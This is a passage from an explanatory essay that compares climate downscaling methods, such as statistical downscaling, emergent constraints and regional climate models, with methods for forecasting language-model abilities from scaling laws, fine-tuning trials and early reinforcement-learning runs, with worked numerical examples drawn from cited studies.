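or about 0.7 days a year. If the average on wet days rises by 10%, to 8.8 mm, there are about 1.2 such days a year. Two quantities are therefore enough to estimate how extreme rain will change, while a neural network for rainfall may have around a million parameters. Benestad adds that a laptop can downscale more than 1,000 climate runs this way in a few hours.

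Benestad favours statistical methods that he helped develop, and his paper is a review with no new comparison between them and neural networks. A reader commented on his blog post *AI/ML climate magic?* (2026) that unrepresentative training data is a problem for every current downscaling method. Benestad acknowledges in the paper that researchers recognised this problem in statistical downscaling long ago, but argues that mathematical constraints make the simpler methods more robust. The experiments by Lütjens and colleagues only partly support this, because their neural network predicted rainfall better than pattern scaling once it was trained on enough climate runs.

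Climate scientists can use simulations of the future climate as training data. According to research that Benestad cites, deep-learning methods accurately reproduce simulated changes in average and extreme rainfall, but only if their training data included simulations of future periods, such as those from regional physics models.

### Sorting questions by difficulty

A benchmark score is an average over questions that can respond differently to scale. Some become steadily easier as models grow, while others stay too hard until models are much larger. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, therefore divided each benchmark into groups of similar questions and fitted a separate curve to each group.

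This helps because a formula that converts average loss into a score works much better when the questions are about equally hard. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.1 on another. If it answers at random according to these probabilities, its expected score is 50%, but its average loss is 1.20, which corresponds to a probability of only 30%. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the expected score is again 50%, and the average loss corresponds to 49.7%.

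Xu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company ByteDance, first trained a series of small models of increasing size. Each model attempted every question 100 times, which gave a list of pass rates for the question, from the smallest model to the largest. The researchers grouped questions with similar lists and fitted this curve to each group:

score = g + (1 − g) × e^(−aC⁻ᵇ − c),

where C is computing power, g is the score from guessing, a and b determine how the score rises, and c sets the ceiling. They discarded groups that showed almost no improvement or could not be extrapolated reliably. Finally, they used another smooth curve to convert the predicted score on the remaining questions into a score on the whole benchmark.

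For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error on eight benchmarks was 1.55 percentage points. OpenAI also left out the hardest problems when it forecast GPT-4's coding score, but it did not then predict the score on the full set. Xu and colleagues' last step makes that prediction possible, but it requires another stationarity assumption: it works only if the discarded questions keep the same relation to the others in larger models. The result also comes from a single large model.

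The same paper contains evidence against relying on average loss alone. Du and colleagues had found that models of different sizes scored almost the same when their losses were equal, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments, smaller models could outperform larger ones on C-Eval, the Chinese exam, at the same training loss. On a set of math word problems, models trained with a constant learning rate did better at a given loss than models whose learning rate fell gradually. This gives some support to Kaplan's warning that a developer could change a model's loss through the learning rate without a matching change in its ability.

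### Predicting the rest of a training run

Two models with the same average loss may predict different parts of a text well, and these differences may be related to what the models can do. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict a language model's future scores from its scores so far, the computing power used between them, and its probabilities for 256,000 separate tokens.

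All of the network's training data came from published models in six sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 24 datasets. Scoring these models on 66 tasks gave 9,504 records of how a score changed during training. The network then used the first 20% of a new training run to predict the scores in the remaining 80%.

Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted from average loss to score, even though the researchers gave the curves the model's true future loss, which a real forecaster would not know. The curves' error was about four times as large on unfamiliar models (Pythia models and OLMo-Hybrid, which has a different architecture) as on familiar models trained with a new random seed.

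Hu and colleagues trained versions of the network with less information to find out which inputs had helped. A version given only past scores achieved about 90% of the reduction in error, and adding the token probabilities achieved the other 10%. Adding their average instead gave no benefit over past scores alone. Individual token probabilities therefore contain information that the average loses, but the model's earlier scores were much more useful.

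The network also estimated its uncertainty by giving a range that should have contained 80% of the later scores, and 77.6% fell inside it. In 76.6% of comparisons between two training runs, it correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curves.

In another test, the researchers withheld 13 randomly chosen tasks from training, and the network predicted them better than S-shaped curves fitted directly to those tasks. This is limited evidence that the network would work on unfamiliar kinds of task, because most of the withheld tasks probably resembled ones in the training data. Nine of the 66 tasks are separate benchmarks and the other 57 are subjects within MMLU, so a random choice of 13 would usually include about 11 MMLU subjects and leave more than 40 for training. All 66 are also classification tasks, in which the model chooses among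 given answers. The network needs data from the first fifth of a run, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue training, but not whether to start.

### Following an expert's solution

Scores are of little use as evidence when a task is so hard that every small model fails. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models an expert-written solution and measured how well they predicted each of its tokens. A model that cannot solve an olympiad problem may still predict the next step well when given the previous ones.

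The researchers calculated 80 proxy metrics from these predictions by combining ten measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens. One measurement is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices. A weighting can, for example, give more importance to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. The experts were strong AI models, but people could also write the solutions.

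In their first test, Patel and colleagues used a combination of metrics to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They chose the combination using four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The best single metric, chosen the same way, reached 0.54, and loss on ordinary web text reached 0.36. The benchmarks in each test were new, but the researchers had already used a random 60% of the models to choose the combination.

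They also forecast how one model, OLMo-3-7B, would improve during training. They fitted curves to its first 80,000 training steps and predicted its scores after 1.4 million, about 18 times as many. The table shows the errors in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Predicted from a proxy metric | Predicted from loss | Predicted from training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
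| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten benchmarks | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metrics had less than half the average error of the other predictors, but were best on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that no single metric worked best everywhere and that these forecasts cover only one model. A developer would have to choose a metric before knowing the final score, much as a climate scientist has to choose which large-scale conditions to use for downscaling before observing the future climate.

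### Emergent constraints

Climate scientists also look for emergent constraints, which are relations across climate models between something observable today and a future change. If such a relation is real, observing the present-day quantity can narrow the range of projections.

Suppose five climate models differ in how much low cloud they lose in warm years, and in how much the planet eventually warms when CO₂ doubles:

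| Model | Cloud lost per degree | Warming from doubled CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2.3 °C |
| B | 2% | 2.9 °C |
| C | 3% | 3.1 °C |
| D | 4% | 3.9 °C |
| E | 5% | 4.3 °C |

The best straight line through these invented values is

warming = 1.8 + 0.5 × cloud loss.

If satellites show a loss of low clouds of 2.4 ± 0.4% per degree, the line gives a warming of 3.0 ± 0.2 °C. The models ranged from 2.3 to 4.3 °C, so the observation seems to have removed most of the uncertainty. The mechanism is also plausible, since low clouds reflect sunlight and losing them adds to the warming.

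With so few models, however, a good fit can easily be luck. Climate models produce thousands of quantities for different places and seasons, and a researcher who searches enough of them will find some that correlate with future warming. In *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining* (2014), Peter Caldwell and colleagues automated such a search, tested 41,741 relations and found that chance could explain all of them. At the usual 5% significance level, about 2,000 would have passed even if none were real. They concluded that such a search can suggest relations, but that researchers then need to test them against a physical explanation.

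Many climate models share code and so can share errors, which makes the problem worse. A correlation of 0.6 across 20 independent models would arise by chance only about once in 200 times. If the 20 models are five groups of four near-copies, there are only five independent cases, and the same correlation would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

A new generation of models provides a better test. In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (2020), Manuel Schlund and colleagues applied 11 published constraints on the warming from doubled CO₂ to the newer CMIP6 models. The relations behind nearly all of them weakened, many by a lot. On average, the constraints allowed a range of warming 51% wider than with the older models. The newer models simulate clouds differently, which probably explains much of the change, but some of the original relations may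 have been accidental.

### Observational scaling laws

The closest AI counterpart is an observational scaling law, which is a scaling relation fitted across already published models instead of a controlled series of training runs. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on a set of standard benchmarks. Three weighted combinations of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.

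Within most model families, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power, but families needed different amounts of computing power to reach the same ability. Ruan and colleagues could therefore put models from different companies on one scale and fit an S-shaped curve to predict the score on a new task from the three combinations.

They fitted these curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, and tested them on 30 trained with more. The tasks included several that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. The curves predicted the larger models' scores much better than training compute did, sometimes even when the smaller models scored only slightly better than guessing. For arithmetic, the researchers had to lower the limit to a quarter of the original compute, because too many of the smaller models already had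 nearly perfect scores.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024, before the next models came out. By September they could check the curves against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The curves again did better than forecasts based on computing power, but they were somewhat off for math problems that models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

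The evidence on AI agents is thinner. The curves accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on two sets of agent tasks from the results of weaker models, but GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the only held-out models the researchers named. Ruan and colleagues also did not account for benchmark questions that may have leaked into the training data. The method needs a model's standard benchmark scores, so to forecast a model before training it, a developer would first have to predict those scores from computing power.

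### How the relations held over time

Ruan and colleagues mostly studied models that had only been pretrained. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses thousands of post-trained models to estimate what good post-training can achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted a boundary that 98% of models should fall below. They chose 98% instead of the best score because of outliers. For example, a small model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on hard math problems, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 8%.

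The researchers divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary to the models in one period and tested it on those in the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. These four benchmarks covered general knowledge, graduate-level science and several kinds of reasoning. The boundary kept rising for math and, to a lesser extent, for following instructions.

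An error of two percentage points matters here because if 96% of models fall below a boundary meant for 98%, twice as many exceed it as intended. A single fixed boundary that ignored computing power had an average error of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve. The tests covered only amounts of computing power that appeared in both periods, so they do not show how well the curve would predict a larger model's performance.

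Such a relation can go out of date quickly, as the math results show. A related analysis in the same paper found that the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on the hard math problems rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Post-training and other improvements had changed what a model of that size could do, much as a new generation of climate models changed the relation between clouds and warming.

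### Choosing which models to hold out

Many published models share a base model, so thousands of them don't amount to thousands of independent cases. The table of frequently used base models in *Prescriptive Scaling* accounts for 1,115 models from the first three months of 2025, and 515 of them were versions of three base models. Over all four periods, 633 models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They had different post-training but the same pretraining, so anything unusual about that pretraining could affect all of them.

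The formula for correlated regional temperatures also applies here. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of r, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.1, the 633 versions of Llama 3 are worth about ten independent models, and with a correlation of 0.5, only two. They are still useful for studying how much post-training can vary, but they are weak evidence about how another base model will behave.

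Related models can also make a test too easy. If a researcher holds out a random tenth of the models, nearly all of the held-out models will have close relatives among the rest. The relation may then seem accurate because the researcher fitted it to almost the same models. Holding out whole families avoids this, although different companies may still train on much of the same text.

The best test depends on the forecast. A developer planning a larger model should hold out the largest existing ones, as Ruan and colleagues did, because the forecast will require extrapolation. A developer planning to use new training methods should hold out the newest models, since older ones cannot show how much those methods will change the relation. A developer planning to do both should run both tests. Dixon and colleagues similarly tested a downscaling method on a future that was not used to fit it, though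 that future was simulated, while the held-out language models are real.

Holding out the strongest models leaves less data for fitting the relation, but only during the test. Afterwards, the developer can refit it on every model, which helps because the largest and newest ones are likely to be the most similar to the next. The test error is still the better guide to how far the new forecast may be wrong, because no models are left to test the refitted relation.

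## Dynamical downscaling and small-scale trials of a task

Dynamical downscaling calculates local weather from physics instead of fitting it to past records. Scientists feed the large-scale weather that a global model projects around a region into a more detailed model of that region. AI developers cannot calculate a future model's abilities this way, but they can try out a task on a small scale, by training an existing model on it or by starting a reinforcement learning run and extrapolating the rest.

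### How a regional model works

A regional climate model divides one region into small grid cells and solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and water in each. Weather keeps crossing the region's edges, so the global model has to supply the conditions there. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) lists these as changing winds, temperature and moisture at the sides, and sea surface temperature and sea ice below. If a storm approaches New Zealand from the west in the global model, it enters the regional model through the western edge, and the regional model calculates what happens when it meets the mountains.

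In a global model with cells 150 km wide, New Zealand's Southern Alps are a low, broad rise. With cells 12 km wide, they are steep enough to force moist air upwards, which brings heavy rain to the west coast and leaves the east much drier. A finer grid also separates land from sea along the coast and represents storms better. *Downscaling with AI reveals the large role of internal variability* (Rampal, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) states that regional models generally simulate extremes more accurately than global ones.

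This detail requires much more computation. Cells that are 12.5 times narrower cover the same area only if there are 156 times as many of them. The time steps must also be about 12.5 times shorter, so the total computation rises about 1,950 times. A region around New Zealand that covers 0.6% of the Earth's surface would therefore need roughly 12 times as much computation as the whole coarse global model. Most regional studies downscale only a few runs for this reason.

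Even a 12 km grid is too coarse to resolve single clouds, so regional models still approximate them. Regional models, like quantile mapping, also cannot correct errors in the large-scale flow, such as a misplaced storm track. When New Zealand's scientists chose global models to downscale, they checked how well each reproduced the large-scale circulation and left out many of the poor ones.

### The missing aerosols in Europe

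A regional model also needs the right forcing inside the region. Aerosols reflect sunlight, so more sunlight reached the ground as the air over Europe became cleaner after 1980. Many European regional models kept aerosols constant and therefore did not simulate this increase.

*Why climate models underestimate the exacerbated summer warming in Western Europe* (Schumacher, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of holding aerosols constant in simulations from CORDEX, an international programme for regional downscaling. Western European summers have warmed by about 2.3 °C since 1980, three times as fast as the global mean. The regional models with constant aerosols understated summer warming by about 0.5 °C there, and by more than 1 °C in parts of Eastern Europe, where aerosols had decreased more. They also understated the rise in the intensity of western European heatwaves by about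 1 °C. In projections for the end of the century, the shortfall in heatwave intensity exceeded 2 °C across large parts of Europe.

Most of the global and regional simulations also underestimated the warming from changes in atmospheric circulation, which added to the shortfall. But the global models that supplied the boundary conditions often warmed too much, which partly offset the missing aerosol effect. A regional model could therefore come close to the observed warming because its errors partly cancelled.

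Omitting changes in aerosols from regional models also affects projections that planners use. *Large discrepancies in summer climate change over Europe* (Boé, Somot and colleagues, 2020) found that regional models projected 1.5 to 2 °C less summer warming over a large area by the end of the century than the global models driving them. The regional models projected a 5% decrease in summer rain, compared with 20% in the global models. Runs of the same regional model with and without changes in aerosols over time confirmed that aerosols played a major role in these differences.

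Aerosols probably don't explain the whole gap. *Multi-model assessment of the role of anthropogenic aerosols in summertime climate change* compares nine pairs of global and regional models. It reports 0.3 °C of extra warming for each fall of 0.1 in aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much aerosols dim sunlight. At that rate, a gap of 1.5 °C would require a fall of 0.5, more than the total optical depth over most of Europe today. Including changes in aerosols brought the regional models closer to the global ones for temperature and sunlight, but not for the water cycle. Boé and colleagues also found differences in clouds and evaporation.

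### Enlarging a regional ensemble with AI

Regional models take so much computing time that scientists rarely have enough runs to separate the forced change in a local extreme from chance. Rampal and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate a regional model, CCAM, using its downscaling of one global model's simulation from 1960 to 2100. One part of the network estimates the predictable local weather from the large-scale winds, temperature and moisture. Another part adds realistic fine detail, and is trained against a critic, a separate network trained to distinguish the generated maps from CCAM's.

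The network downscales a simulation in three or four minutes, far less time than a regional model needs. The researchers used it to produce more than 15,000 simulated years from 20 global models, including 40 runs of one model and 20 of another. They also applied it to two global models that were not used in its training but that CCAM had already downscaled. Its projected changes in average and extreme weather agreed reasonably well with CCAM's.

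The 40 runs show how much noise the finer detail adds. The table compares the signal-to-noise ratio for the heaviest day of rain and the hottest day in ten years, averaged over New Zealand's land area. The changes are from 1986–2005 to 2080–2099 under high emissions.

| Ten-year extreme | Global model | After downscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest day of rain | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| Hottest day | 3.22 | 3.27 |

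If the changes follow a normal distribution, the chance that a single run's change in extreme rain has the opposite sign to the forced change rises from 13% to 22% with downscaling. For the hottest day, downscaling makes almost no difference. In Christchurch, the change in the heaviest rain ranged from a 30% decrease to a 150% increase across runs.

Internal variability accounted for more than half of the uncertainty in extreme rain at the end of the century, more than the differences between climate models or between emissions paths. For temperature, it accounted for about 11% of the uncertainty in yearly extremes and 27% in ten-year extremes. Averaging rain over the whole country considerably reduced the role of chance. Scientists can therefore estimate the likelihood of an extreme downpour somewhere in New Zealand better than they can predict where it will fall.

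The random part also grew with warming. In the 40 runs, the variance of the heaviest rain in ten years was 72% higher at the end of the century than in 1986–2005. An estimate of noise based on today's climate would therefore be too low for the end of the century.

An ordinary regional ensemble is too small to show much of this. Rampal and colleagues had six CCAM runs for comparison, which happened to fall into two clusters in Christchurch. By the formula Deser and colleagues used, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.77 requires 14 runs.

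The network copies CCAM, however, including any errors in how CCAM simulates rain over mountains. The forced changes after downscaling differed from the global model's by 20 to 40% of the overall signal, and another regional model might have changed them differently. The researchers suggest testing this by training networks on several regional models. *Dynamical-generative downscaling of climate model ensembles* (2024) combines a regional model with a generative network, which keeps more of the physics and still takes 85% less computing than dynamical downscaling.

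### What it would mean to run the last step

In one sense, AI developers know the equations of a language model better than climate scientists know those of the atmosphere. Every calculation inside the network is ordinary arithmetic that the developers wrote themselves. But they don't know the values of a future model's parameters, which exist only after training.

A global climate model supplies a regional model with winds, temperatures and moisture along its edges, whereas a loss forecast supplies only one number. Many different sets of parameters could produce the same loss, so the loss alone can't serve as the starting point for a similar calculation. To carry out the last step literally, a developer would have to train the large model and test it, which the forecast was meant to avoid.

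Developers can instead run the last step on a model they already have. They can fine-tune it on a task, or train it briefly with reinforcement learning, and measure its performance on that task. They then have to extrapolate from the existing model to the next one, or from the short run to the long one.

### Fine-tuning to find where an ability begins

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to forecast an ability while every available model still scores at chance level. They compared models given only a few worked examples in the prompt with copies fine-tuned on the task. The fine-tuned copies began to improve at a higher loss, which means that weaker models showed the improvement. With more fine-tuning data, it began at an even higher loss.

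The researchers assumed that the score stays flat until the loss L falls to a threshold E, and then rises in a straight line:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0),

where B is the flat score and A the slope. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)ᵃ + C,

where k, a and C are fitted numbers. To predict when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the number of examples in the prompt.

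Suppose that a is 1, k is 0.05 and C is 1.7, using natural logarithms. These invented values give the following thresholds:

| Examples | Loss at which scores begin to rise |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 1.93 |
| 5, in the prompt only | 1.78 |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.9 can observe the first three thresholds and extrapolate to the fourth. The smallest sets of examples matter most because they are closest to the case the developer wants to predict. Snell and colleagues gave them extra weight, and often used only a few hundred examples.

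They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of public models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the smallest model and used the two larger ones to find the true threshold. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method worked, comparing the computing power behind the best model in the fit with that behind the first model past the threshold:

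| Task | Computing power ahead |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

In these figures, a prediction counts as successful if it is within 0.1 of the actual loss, which is generous. For models trained on a trillion tokens, the Hoffmann formula puts the loss of a 13-billion-parameter model only about 0.10 below that of a 3-billion-parameter model. OpenLLaMA's losses need not follow that formula, and many of the errors were much smaller than the limit. But an error close to the limit could correspond to as large a difference in computing power as the forecast spans. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed even though another, made from weaker models, succeeded.

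The formula did correctly predict, from the 3-billion-parameter models alone, which version of OpenLLaMA would begin to improve on MMLU first. The second version used different training data, and its larger models began to improve earlier. A developer could use the method to compare training datasets before paying to train large models.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder task, the programming benchmark APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that models trained on the same data would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this with.

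Even a correct threshold can only be used to predict when improvement will begin, not how good the model will become. The predictions are also for prompted models that have had no post-training. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability that is already there.

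### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the part of training that pretraining loss leaves out, so forecasts of its results would fill an important gap. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the problem, where a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip. They described the success rate R after an amount of computing power C with an S-shaped curve:

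R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, M is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness. When B is 1.7, the model has made 76% of that gain at 2M and 91% at 4M.

The main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured the model's success rate on 1,000 math problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. The curve they fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run. It predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the success rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 100%. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

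Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other. This is a small error, but the test was fairly easy in some respects. The forecast extended a half-finished run with the same model and training method, and the 1,000 problems came from the same collection as the training problems. A developer could not have used this test to predict how a different pretrained model would respond.

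The fit also depended on a stable training method, and the researchers' initial method became unstable beyond about 3,500 GPU-hours. Some methods that looked better at first levelled off at lower performance. With small batches of problems, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while success on the held-out problems was still rising. Even an accurate forecast of that success could therefore have given the wrong impression of the model's wider abilities.

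Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts on other kinds of task in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems and another on math and programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then extended the runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the computing power used. The forecasts were reliable for math and for the average across benchmarks, but much less reliable for programming and planning.

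They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost identical, so a good fit to those steps was not enough to choose between them. Afterwards, the run trained only on math followed the simpler curve more closely, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

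The same math training also changed the performance of Qwen and Google's Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside math. A trial on one pretrained model is therefore a poor guide to side effects in another.

Forecasting is even harder when nobody has selected a stable method. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) examines whether language models can predict the results of training runs. In forecasting reinforcement learning rewards, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. Models trained on records of public runs did worse than a forecast that repeated the last reward. None of the methods reliably predicted that a run would fail.

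A developer planning a new model also needs to know how the results depend on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with chess. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written reasoning and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted final performance well. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. A loss-based forecast would need this kind of relation, but chess has fixed rules and a single kind of puzzle.

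*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) attempts longer extrapolations, testing its fitted laws on runs with 10 to 100 times as much computing power. It still describes how reinforcement learning scales as poorly understood.

### How far the likeness goes

Regional models and trials of a task both replace part of a fitted relation with something that researchers actually run, but they do not replace the same part:

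| Method | What researchers run | What they need from elsewhere | What they fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional climate model | Weather inside the region | Weather at the edges, sea temperatures and forcing | Approximations for clouds and other small processes |
| Fine-tuning trial | Training of weaker models on the task | A loss forecast for the larger model | The threshold for a model without fine-tuning |
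| Reinforcement learning trial | The early part of a run | A pretrained model and a training method | The rest of the run |

A regional model can simulate a world 3 °C warmer directly because the equations of motion for air and water will still hold there, although its approximations for clouds may fail. The AI trials have no equivalent equations, so developers who extrapolate from them to a stronger model still depend on the stationarity assumption. Lourie and colleagues cite a survey that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

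The trials do have one advantage over regional models, because fine-tuning a language model produces a measurement of a real system rather than another simulation. Snell and colleagues, for example, can directly observe whether a fine-tuned model solves a problem.

Both approaches still depend on a correct description of the larger system. Snell and colleagues predicted a threshold loss for APPS and needed LLaMA 2's scaling law to convert it into a number of parameters. If that law were wrong, the predicted model size would be wrong even if the threshold were right. Similarly, a perfect regional model will put rain in the wrong place if the winds it takes from the global model are wrong.

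A trial can also leave out something that will change in the full run, as the European models left out aerosols. Khatri and colleagues found that letting a model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. With their initial method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A developer who used shorter answers or less precise arithmetic in the trial than in the full run would underestimate the finished model's performance, however well the curve fitted the trial.
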